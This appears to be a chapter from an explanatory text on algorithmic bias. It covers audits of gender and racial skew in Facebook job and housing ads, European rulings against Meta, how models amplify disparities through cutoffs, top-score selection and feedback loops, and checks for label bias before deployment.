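Researchers noticed skewed ads years before they could explain them. Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithm-Based Advertising* (2021) describes a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads offering to look for arrest records than searches for names common among white Americans. In 2015 Datta, Tschantz and Datta found that Google showed fewer ads related to high-paying jobs to accounts with gender set to female.

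Neither study could identify the cause, and Datta's team wrote, "We cannot determine who caused these findings." The advertisers might have targeted one group or been outbid by rivals for certain users, or Google might have predicted that the groups would respond differently.

### The same audience, different ads

Ali's team could rule out some of these explanations because it bought the ads itself, spending more than $8,500. The researchers ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the picture, text and link. If more men were online at a certain hour, or shops were bidding heavily to reach women, every ad in the set would be affected. A large difference in who saw each ad would therefore suggest that Facebook was treating the ads' content differently.

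Facebook reports an ad's audience by sex and region but not by race, so the team used North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race and address. The researchers divided the state's main media regions into two sets, one including Raleigh and the other Charlotte. They uploaded a list of white voters from the first set and Black voters from the second. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen an ad, that person was probably white. About 10% of the people reached were outside the chosen regions, so the team couldn't infer their race.

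The researchers first tried the method on ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience for the country music ad was 80% white, while the audience for the hip-hop ad was 13% white. This gap may be harmless, since people's tastes in music differ.

They then advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours. Each ad had five versions, with a photograph of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people at all. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Janitor ads were shown mostly to women and mostly to Black users. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

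The audiences for housing ads showed little skew by sex but differed by race. The team advertised cheap and luxury homes, for rent and for sale, and the Black share of each ad's audience ranged from 51% to over 72%.

An ad that only linked to Google ran alongside the housing ads and also reached a mostly Black audience. This may only mean that more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook, or that they used it more at the time. A lopsided audience for a single ad is therefore weak evidence of skew, and comparing the audiences of ads that ran together gives much better evidence.

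The racial results for the job ads are less certain than the results for sex, because Facebook reported sex directly but not race. People around Charlotte might be more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, whatever their race, and the method would count this as a racial difference. The researchers guarded against this for the housing ads by running each ad again with a list that swapped the regions, but they used only one list for the job ads.

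These were also the researchers' own ads, and another employer's ad for lumberjacks might reach a different audience. Ali's team makes no claim about job or housing ads in general, although it thinks real advertisers probably encounter similar skew.

### Pictures that people couldn't see

Facebook might have shown the lumber ad to a balanced audience at first and adjusted after more men clicked, or it might have predicted who would respond before anyone had seen the ad. To find out which, Ali's team used two ads with no legal significance, one about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics.

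The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. Most of this difference came from the pictures. When the ads had no picture, text or headline, and only linked to a bodybuilding or cosmetics website, their audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively.

The gap was there from the start of each ad's run. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had almost completely reversed, although men and women hadn't significantly changed how often they clicked.

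This suggested that software was examining the pictures. To check, the researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Some image files store a transparency level for each pixel, so the copies looked like white squares on Facebook even though the files still contained the pictures.

The team ran the transparent pictures alongside the originals and some truly blank squares, all with the same text and link. When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the US, those with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were 58% men, compared with 44% for those with feminine pictures. The transparent copies reached about the same audiences as the originals.

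People looking at a white square couldn't have reacted to the picture hidden in it, so the difference must have come from Facebook's software, which processed the image and predicted who would find the ad relevant.

However, the experiment rules out only reactions to these particular ads as the cause of the skew. The software must have learned that bodybuilding pictures appeal to men, most likely from how people responded to earlier ads. Nobody outside Facebook could examine the training data to confirm this. If the model did learn this way, each skewed audience could also influence the next round of training.

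The gap between masculine and feminine pictures was only about four percentage points when the team used narrower audiences, made from lists of random phone numbers. This fits the suggestion that the delivery system can skew more when targeting is broad.

### A science careers ad that reached fewer women

The marketing professors Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found a skew that predicted clicks don't easily explain. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), they advertised information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths on Facebook in 191 countries. They targeted all adults with the same maximum bid for men and women, initially 20 cents per click.

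Over 20% more men than women saw the ad. Men accounted for a third more views than women among people aged 25 to 34, and 45% more among those aged 35 to 44.

Women who saw this ad clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time compared with 0.131%, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from a model trained on biased data in which women rarely clicked on such ads. Lower Facebook use doesn't seem to explain it either, since women made up 54% of US users and were more active than men.

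Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the platform had learned the skew from local prejudice. They compared their results with World Bank data on women's education, employment and legal equality, and found that the skew was no larger in countries where women were worse off.

The best remaining explanation was that women cost more to reach. Facebook suggests how much advertisers should bid for different groups, and its suggested bids averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women. The extra cost was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, roughly the ages at which the skew was largest.

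Showing ads to women may cost more because women are more likely to buy. Lambrecht and Tucker found in data from an online retailer of household goods that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who clicked to buy something. Such a retailer has good reason to bid more to reach women, and each bid it wins takes a slot that a careers ad could have filled.

The actual click rates show how this could work in an auction. If ad quality is ignored and the careers website bids $0.20 per click, a thousand views by men are worth 1.31 clicks × $0.20 = $0.26, and a thousand views by women are worth 1.67 clicks × $0.20 = $0.33. If the best competing ad is worth $0.25 per thousand views for men and $0.40 for women, the careers ad is shown to men but not to women, even though women are more likely to click on it.

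The website paid almost exactly 12 cents per click for both sexes, which is compatible with this explanation because Facebook reported prices only for the auctions the website won. With the same maximum bid for everyone, the website would have lost the auctions for women who were more expensive to reach, and those auctions never entered the average. These missing prices are a version of the selective labels problem in hiring.

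The click rates have the same limitation, because they cover only the women Facebook chose to show the ad to. If the model underestimated women's interest in science, the ad would have won auctions only for women with unusually high predicted click rates, and those women might well have clicked more often than the men. So the higher click rate suggests that women had to be likelier than men to click before Facebook showed them the ad, but it can't show whether prices or biased predictions were the cause. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't inspect the algorithm, and they describe their evidence on price as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

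They ran similar ads on three other platforms. Google's network and Twitter both showed the ads to more men than women, and on Google women again clicked more often than men. On Instagram, men accounted for 9,595 views and women for 1,560. Women on Instagram clicked less than half as often as men, however, so predicted clicks may well have contributed to the gap in views.

The study's findings make it harder to infer biased click data from a skewed audience, as people often do. An ad can reach mostly men because the model predicts that women won't click on it or because other advertisers bid more to reach women, and the audience figures look the same in both cases.

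### The budget test

If women cost more to reach, an advertiser who spends more should reach a larger share of them. Ali's team tested this by running identical ads with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted the lists of random phone numbers.

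The ad never changed, so a change in the prediction for each user is unlikely to explain the effect. It also seems unlikely that a small budget went to the most likely clickers, who happened to be men, and that a larger one had to reach beyond them. Spending $50 a day wouldn't come close to exhausting the likely clickers among all US Facebook users, the audience for which the effect was strongest. This is good evidence that competition for users can produce skew by itself.

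However, price doesn't explain most of the skew in the job ads. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 changed the share of men by a little over ten percentage points. Changing the content from supermarket jobs to lumber jobs on the same budget changed it by about 75 points.

The two causes can also work together. An ad that few people want to click on has a low total value for every user, so it tends to lose the more expensive users to other ads. Two job ads with the same budget could therefore reach different proportions of women even if the model expected men and women to respond equally to each ad. The budget test suggests that this effect is too small to explain an audience that is 90% male.

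Turning off the predictions for job ads would therefore remove one cause of skew but not the other, the higher price of reaching women. The simplest way for an employer to correct that imbalance would be to buy a separate campaign for women, with a higher bid. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the ad because its rules to prevent discrimination don't allow employment ads that exclude either sex.

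Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could let advertisers ask for their ads to be distributed equally across groups. They think publishing the algorithm's code would have helped less, because it would probably have shown only what looked like a reasonable attempt to keep advertisers' costs down. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built a correction called the Variance Reduction System under a settlement with the US government.

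### Qualifications and real interest

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber jobs, or that more men want them. When Global Witness, a campaign group, complained to British regulators about Facebook's job ads, a company spokesperson said that the system is meant to show people "ads they will be most interested in".

US employment law lets employers express a preference based on the qualifications a job requires, and a platform might claim the same exception for how it delivers job ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but were at companies with different workforces.

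| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: more than half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers |

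Someone who can deliver pizza can probably deliver groceries, so if Facebook matched ads only to qualifications, the delivery job ads for Domino's and Instacart should have reached about the same proportion of women. If ad delivery reflected who currently does each job, the Instacart ad should have reached a higher proportion of women.

Imana and colleagues ran each pair of ads three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn, using audiences with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They wrote neutral text and used company logos or office pictures, so no photograph of a worker could affect the result.

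On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender skew in the same direction as the workforces. The ads for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller reached a higher proportion of women than those for Domino's, Nvidia and the car dealer, respectively. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth was only just significant.

The researchers ran these tests with the "conversions" objective, which tells Facebook to look for people likely to act on the ad. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which tells it to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job still showed a significant skew. An employer who asks for applicants may therefore be making the skew worse without knowing it, but Facebook can't blame the skew entirely on that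 choice.

The audit is strong evidence that differences in qualifications don't explain the skew on Facebook, but weaker evidence against differences in interest. Women may be more likely to click on an ad for grocery delivery jobs than on one for pizza delivery jobs, perhaps because they know other women who do that work. Facebook's predictions would then be accurate, and the skew would be historical bias, not label bias. Even so, the legal exception wouldn't apply, because it covers what a job requires, not how popular the job is with one sex.

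The comparison with LinkedIn is encouraging but less certain. LinkedIn didn't report its ads' audiences by sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, much as Ali's team had inferred race. In one set of runs, LinkedIn also withheld the location for 31% to 44% of ad views. In one of those runs, women accounted for 54% of the identifiable views of the Instacart ad, compared with 49% for Domino's. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be a real skew that the test had too few views to confirm.

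### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Facebook users cannot see the job ads shown to other people. Ali's team points out that someone reading a newspaper aimed at a different audience can at least see the ads in it. Complaints about ad delivery therefore tend to depend on organisations that buy ads themselves.

Global Witness did this in the Netherlands, France, the UK, Ireland, India and South Africa. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in an interview with Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them. After about a week, ads for mechanics and electricians had gone mostly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women.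 These tests compared very different jobs, so they account for differences in qualifications less well than Imana's audit does.

The findings led to complaints in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

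The ruling refers to "prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender" in showing vacancies to Dutch users, as translated in HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. The Institute relied on Dutch equal treatment law, which is partly based on EU law, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. According to a CNN story carried by KVIA, it held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm didn't discriminate, which put the burden of explanation on the company that has the data.

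Meta maintained throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants had also found that some ads reached certain age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

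Both decisions concern the effect on users, so they don't establish how much of it comes from predictions and how much from prices. According to Bannor's account of the Dutch hearing, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender, among other information, to decide who sees which ads. If so, the system can distinguish between men and women without a proxy. Removing gender might still change little, because a person's interests can reveal it and shops would keep bidding more for the people who buy the most.

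## When a model amplifies a disparity instead of copying it

A model amplifies a disparity when its decisions differ between groups by more than the data it learned from. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners, writes this as

amplification = Δ_model − Δ_data,

where each Δ is a gap between two groups. If recruiters hired 30% of men and 20% of women, and a model trained on their decisions picks 35% and 15%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 20, so the amplification is 10 points. Zero means that the model copied the gap, and a negative number means that it shrank it.

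A model can be unfair without amplifying a disparity. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found almost no amplification in COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, at nearly every cutoff they tried, even though its error rates differ for Black and white defendants.

In the earlier example of patients in the north and south of a city, the gap in average scores was never larger than the gap in costs. But a disparity can grow when software turns a probability into a yes or no, when only the very highest scores count, or when decisions shape the next round of training data.

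### Turning a probability into a yes or no

Suppose a firm hired 60% of its male applicants and 40% of equally qualified women. A model trained on those decisions, with sex as its only input, predicts a 60% chance of being hired for every man and 40% for every woman, matching the past rates. If the firm then hires everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it hires all of the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

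This rule agrees with the past decisions 60% of the time. A lottery that accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women would keep the original gap but agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who wants the most accurate yes-or-no answers will therefore choose the rule that amplifies the gap.

Better inputs reduce the problem because they move the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated that if 75% of cases belong to one class and the inputs separate the two classes by only half a standard deviation, the most accurate classifier possible puts nearly everyone in the larger class, and any correction makes it less accurate.

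They also found that, with too little training data, the usual training method gives too much weight to inputs that predict the label only weakly. If most of those inputs point towards the same class, the model predicts that class too often. Removing these weak inputs reduced the amplification without harming accuracy.

In the best-known experiment, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained software to recognise the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in only 16% of the software's predictions for new pictures. Across all the activities, the share of the more common sex rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by about 7 points for activities that were already heavily male or female. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so cooking is not a typical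 example.

Zhao's team ran a similar test on objects, such as keyboards and forks, and Wang and Russakovsky later reanalysed the predictions. The software had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cutoff until the software labelled the right number of people as men cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all the amplification in this test came from the cutoff. The more elaborate correction that Zhao's team had designed reduced it only to 0.021.

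The clearest measurement from a product in use comes from predictions of American voters' race, which campaigns and researchers buy because many states don't record it. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, studied a widely used commercial file that gives each voter a probability for each race and a single label for the most likely one. In North Carolina, where voters state their own race, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as Black than identified as Black. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and labelling each voter with the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9.

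Picking the most likely label for each voter gave a lower count of voters of colour than adding up the probabilities in 48 of the 50 states. Hawaii was an exception because its largest group is Asian, and the labels overcounted that group. Dong and colleagues could remove this part of the error by choosing the labels jointly so that the totals matched the probabilities, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

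### Easy groups and noisy labels

Amplification depends partly on whether a model can recognise the group more easily than the thing it is supposed to predict. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) tested this by overlaying two pictures, one showing the class to be predicted and the other showing the group. The model amplified the link between group and class when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture, and weakened it when the group picture was faint.

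In related experiments, the groups were marked by inverting the colours of some images, a change that a model can detect almost perfectly. Amplification was strongest early in training, before the model had learned to recognise the objects. Very small models amplified the disparity most, and very large models amplified it more than mid-sized ones. Beyond a certain point, extra training data reduced amplification.

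These were artificial groups in small images, but résumés are similar in some ways. An applicant's sex is easy to infer from the text, as Isley's experiment with embeddings showed, but their ability is hard to judge.

Noise in the labels can also contribute to amplification. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that response 65% of the time.

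To find out why, the researchers retrained the network on two artificial sets of labels, both tilted towards "sad" by the same three points. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the tilt in the network's answers stayed at three points, but when they were otherwise random, the network answered "sad" every time. Random labels gave it no other pattern to learn, so the best guess was always the more common answer, as in the firm that accepted every man. Subjective ratings of job candidates probably carry a higher risk of amplification than consistent ratings with the same tilt.

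### Selecting only the top scores

A small gap in average scores can become a large gap in selection rates when there are few places. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

| Cutoff, as a percentile of group A | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
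| 90th | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 97th | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.35 |

Whether this counts as amplification depends on the measure. The difference between the rates shrinks from 12 percentage points at the median to 1.5 at the 97th percentile, while the ratio becomes more unequal. For a scarce opportunity the ratio is usually more informative, since it shows that a member of group B has half the chance that a member of group A has.

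A high cutoff can create a disparity even if both groups have the same average score. Suppose the inputs describe group B less well, so the model gives its members scores closer to the average, with a spread 0.8 times that of group A. A cutoff at the median selects half of each group, but a cutoff at group A's 97th percentile selects 3.0% of group A and 0.9% of group B.

A panel of people would produce the same result if they ranked applicants in the same order and selected the same number.

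### When decisions become training data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a feedback loop as a process in which a model's training data depend on decisions made using its earlier predictions. Whether such a loop makes a bias grow depends on how the system uses the new data.

Suppose a platform shows a job ad 6,000 times to men and 4,000 times to women. Both groups click 2% of the time, so the platform records 120 clicks from men and 80 from women. It then has to divide the next 10,000 views between men and women.

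| Rule for dividing the views | Men's share next time | What happens after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to click rates | 50% | Stays balanced |
| In proportion to click counts | 60% | Stays at 60% |
| Everything to the group with more clicks | 100% | Women never see the ad, so they can't click on it |

Only the last rule amplifies the original imbalance. Splitting views in proportion to clicks still exaggerates small real differences, though. If men click 2.2% of the time and women 2.0%, a platform that starts with an even split and resets the split each round to match the latest click counts will give men 72% of views after ten rounds and 99% after fifty.

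Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for software that decides where to send police. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the model adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

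When two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend on the starting counts. If both neighbourhoods start with a count of one, every possible division is equally likely, so even the long-run division doesn't reveal that the crime rates are equal. When officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the software eventually sends all patrols to the second.

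Ensign's team then simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police go, weakened the feedback loop but didn't eliminate it.

The remedy was to discard some of the crimes that officers found, and to discard more of them in the places officers visited most. This has much the same effect as using click rates instead of click counts. It brought the simulated patrols close to the correct division, but in those simulations officers found crimes, and residents reported them, at rates that matched the true amount of crime. If officers record more offences per visit in one neighbourhood for other reasons, the correction will not remove that bias.

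The choice of algorithm also affects how quickly a feedback loop takes hold. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated predictive policing in Baltimore. In 75% of the scenarios, the gap in police numbers between neighbourhoods changed most slowly under the method that mapped crime from long-term records.

### How much does feedback add?

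Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, measured how much repeated retraining adds to a single model's amplification. They used the same collection of photographs as Zhao's team and picked activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. They then retrained it 16 times, adding pictures that the previous model had labelled. The figure rose to 97% when 80% of the new labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did.

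So the first model accounted for 20 of the 27 points, before any feedback had occurred. In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and 90 rounds of retraining raised the share of "dog" predictions by less than one percentage point.

Taori and Hashimoto attribute the difference between amplifying and copying a disparity to how closely a model's answers match the proportions in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the women pictured in hospital uniforms are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all as nurses, and the next model learns from those labels. A model that randomly labels two-thirds of them as nurses mislabels more pictures but keeps the proportions stable. New labels from people also limit how far the proportions shift.

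Decisions can also change the people themselves. Baumann simulated a system in which a favourable decision made a good outcome 20% more likely and an unfavourable one made it 20% less likely. The model started without bias and gradually learned to predict the altered outcomes. Its error grew for a long time, then levelled off.

People can also pass the bias on. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, new participants judged the faces and then saw the biased network's answers. Their initial judgments became more biased, rising from 50% "more sad" before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% by the last block of trials. There was no such rise when participants saw other people's answers instead.

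The researchers tested the same idea with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing its pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager more often than before, while those who had seen abstract patterns did not. This is good evidence of a short-term effect on opinions, but the experiment didn't test whether it changes whom anyone hires, or whether those choices end up back in the training data.

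A direct way to isolate feedback is to compare a regularly retrained system with an identical one trained only once. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) does this in a simulation of how recommendations affect which places people visit. Researchers could make the same comparison for a hiring tool or an ad platform, but only with access to the system.

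### Amplification in hiring, healthcare and advertising

In hiring, amplification is plausible at St George's and only assumed at Amazon. Franglen's program deducted the same number of points from every applicant with a non-European name, whereas the panel may have been less consistent. The program's consistency could have widened the gap, but nobody published its selection rates alongside the panel's. There are no selection rates for Amazon. Hiring the top five of 100 résumés, as Amazon hoped to do, would have made small differences in score matter more, and a model with 50,000 terms and limited data could easily have overweighted weak terms.

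The closest thing to a measurement of amplification in hiring is a simulation by Li and colleagues. A standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews but raised women's share. This isn't a strict test of amplification, because the model learned from who was hired after an interview, not from whom recruiters chose to interview. A hard decision can also favour the disadvantaged group, as in Cowgill's theory.

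In the healthcare study, the score was well calibrated for cost, so it copied the disparity in spending fairly closely. The cutoff at the 97th percentile may have magnified the disparity's effect on who got help, but the researchers didn't compare the disparity in selection with the one in the cost data. Feedback is only an assumption, and it could work in either direction. A patient left out of the programme may keep missing appointments and so keep costing little. But a patient who joins and stays out of hospital will also cost less, which could lower their score the following year.

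Researchers have measured large skews in advertising, but they haven't measured amplification. Amplification is very plausible, because the auction gives the whole slot to the ad with the highest total value, even if its lead is small. Ali and colleagues mention two practices that may reduce this effect: platforms sometimes pass over an advertiser that has just reached the same user, and they try to spread each budget over time. Feedback from earlier ads could plausibly amplify skews too. To measure amplification, researchers would need to know how often men and women clicked on the ads that trained the model, which Facebook doesn't publish.

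## Tests that can be run before a model is used

A developer can look for most of these faults before a model makes any decisions, and the easiest check doesn't need a model. Early testing also avoids the problem that once a hospital gives extra care to the patients with the highest scores, their health may improve, which makes it harder to judge whether the scores were right. Obermeyer and colleagues had to run extra analyses to rule out a large effect of this kind.

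### Comparing the target and the label on paper

The developer can start by writing down what the organisation wants to know and what the model will predict, then looking for research on whether the relationship between the two differs by group.

For the healthcare score, the note would have listed "need for care" and "next year's medical cost". A search could have turned up *Black-White Differences in the Use of Medical Care by the Elderly* (1997), in which Escarce and Puffer studied people aged 65 or over in a 1987 national survey. The survey recorded medical spending and detailed measures of health, including chronic conditions, recent symptoms, days of illness and difficulty walking or lifting.

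The problem was not visible in average medical spending, which was $4,764 for Black people and $4,236 for white people, a difference that could be due to chance. But the Black people were in worse health. Among people of the same age, sex and health, and with similar beliefs about medical care, 94.9% of white people and 85.0% of Black people had any medical spending that year. Among those who had some, white people's spending was 11.5% higher. Multiplying the two differences suggests that spending was roughly a quarter higher for white people than for similar Black people.

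Escarce and Puffer also compared people with similar incomes, education and insurance. The gap in the share with any spending then narrowed to 94.3% against 91.7%, and the gap in the amount spent was no longer statistically significant. But label bias concerns people with equal needs, whatever their income. If poverty keeps someone from seeing a doctor, a model that predicts cost will still give that person a low score. A developer who saw only the adjusted comparison might therefore have underestimated the problem.

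The developer couldn't have worked out from the results how large the gap would be in its own data, because the patients in the 2019 study were younger, 51 on average, and most had commercial insurance. The results were still a good reason to check, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers had known about the lower spending for at least two decades.

The same exercise could have helped the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, its algorithm's label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. Writing down both the goal and the label would have raised the question of who makes more honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the algorithm's errors affected people unequally by age, disability and other characteristics.

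At St George's, the note would have paired "who will make a good doctor" with "what grade the panel gives", which raises the question of whether the panel graded fairly. For a job ad on Facebook, it would have paired "who would want this job" with "who clicks". This test finds only differences that someone has already studied or can imagine, and there is rarely any published research on one company's recruiters.

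### Checking the score against several outcomes

After building a model, the developer can sort people into bands by score and compare the groups' average outcomes within each band. This requires a record of each person's group and at least one outcome that measures the target more closely than the label does. This test revealed the bias in the healthcare score, because patients with equal scores had similar costs across groups but unequal health.

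The industry had been doing only part of this test. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, using insurance records for a million people. Besides each model's overall accuracy, they calculated "predictive ratios" to find groups for whom it was wrong on average:

predictive ratio = group's average score ÷ group's average cost,

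with both averages scaled to 1 for the whole population. For example, a group with an average score of 1.2 and an average cost of 1.5 has a predictive ratio of 80%, so the model underestimates its costs by a fifth.

Hileman and Steele calculated these ratios by illness, age and sex, level of spending, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. They warned against relying on a single measure of accuracy and offered several so that users could choose one that suited their purpose, but all the measures compared the score with cost.

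Adding race to the list wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the 2019 study, Black patients cost about 3% more than white patients at the median score and about 4% more in the top 5% of scores, so the predictive ratios would have been close to 100%. The actuaries' records included diagnoses, so they could also have compared the scores with illness, but they would have needed data on both illness and race to find the gap.

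This test misses any error that all the outcomes share. For example, costs and diagnoses both miss illness in people who never see a doctor. Similarly, an employer that checks a résumé score against performance reviews will miss any prejudices that the reviewers share with the recruiters.

### Training on other labels

Developers can also retrain the model on a different label, keep everything else the same, and compare who gets selected. They need several labels for the same people, and must know each person's group to compare the results.

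Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, each to predict a different label. Among the patients with the highest scores, the choice of label changed the shares of costs and chronic conditions they accounted for by less than 5 percentage points, but changed the Black share of the group by 12.6 points. Ordinary accuracy figures therefore wouldn't have prompted anyone to change the label.

The team also simulated a programme with places for 1.3% of patients. Choosing those with the highest predicted costs produced a group that was 17.2% Black, compared with 29.2% when choosing those with the worst predicted health.

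A large difference like this shows that somebody needs to justify the choice of label, but it doesn't show which label is better. A small difference doesn't prove that either label is sound, because both can have the same fault. For example, models trained on medical costs and on the number of doctor's appointments would probably select similar patients, because both labels depend on access to care.

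In hiring, changing the outcome a model is trained to predict can change which group it favors, as in Rambachan and Roth's hypothetical example. Amazon would have needed job performance records to test a different outcome, and nobody has reported whether its team had any.

Facebook could train one model on clicks and another on completed job applications. If the second model showed job ads to more women, clicks were understating women's interest. This comparison would not reveal any skew caused by the higher price of showing ads to women.

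### Predicting the protected attribute from the inputs

The developer can test whether label bias could reach the scores through proxy inputs by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's inputs. This requires a sample of people whose group is known, but no outcome data. The second model's AUC measures how well the inputs predict a person's group.

Amazon could have run this test after its engineers neutralised particular terms. If the remaining terms still predicted an applicant's sex, the engineers would have known that the edit wasn't enough. In the admissions experiment, for example, a model could still predict gender from the redacted applications.

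A high AUC shows that a model could learn label bias through its inputs, but it doesn't show that the label is biased. A low AUC doesn't rule out the problem. In the healthcare case, a patient's low costs one year could lower the next year's score even if those costs didn't help predict the patient's race.

Ceccon and colleagues combine the AUC with a label check and a comparison of group sizes, and call the result a Data Bias Profile. The label check measures how often a model trained on the recorded labels ranks a person with a positive label above a person with a negative one, so it does not require a trustworthy outcome.

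The "separation difference" is the average of two gaps in how accurately a model ranks suitable people above unsuitable ones. Suppose a hiring model ranks a suitable man above an unsuitable woman 90% of the time, but a suitable woman above an unsuitable man only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time when comparing men with men and 76% of the time when comparing women with women, a gap of 4 points. The separation difference is then 12 points. Bad labels can raise it because women whom managers wrongly marked as unsuitable look just like the women they marked as suitable, so the model is less accurate at separating the two.

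When Ceccon and colleagues added false labels to their datasets, the measure detected them. But the researchers seem to have chosen the labels at random, and real prejudice can be much more consistent. A model trained on the decisions of Franglen's program, with names among the inputs, could learn the program's fixed deduction for non-European names exactly. It would then rank every pair of applicants correctly, and the separation difference would be zero.

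Real differences between groups can also raise the measure. If the men in the file are better qualified on average, a suitable man will usually outrank an unsuitable woman even when every label is right. The measure therefore detects careless labelling better than systematic discrimination.

### Changing only the signals of sex or race

In a swap test, the developer makes two versions of the same application that differ only in signals of sex or race, and compares their scores. The test doesn't require data on outcomes or records of applicants' sex or race. Collier did this by hand at St George's, where changing one applicant's sex and race changed the result from an interview to a rejection. The school could have run the same test in 1979, when it was checking whether the program agreed with the panel.

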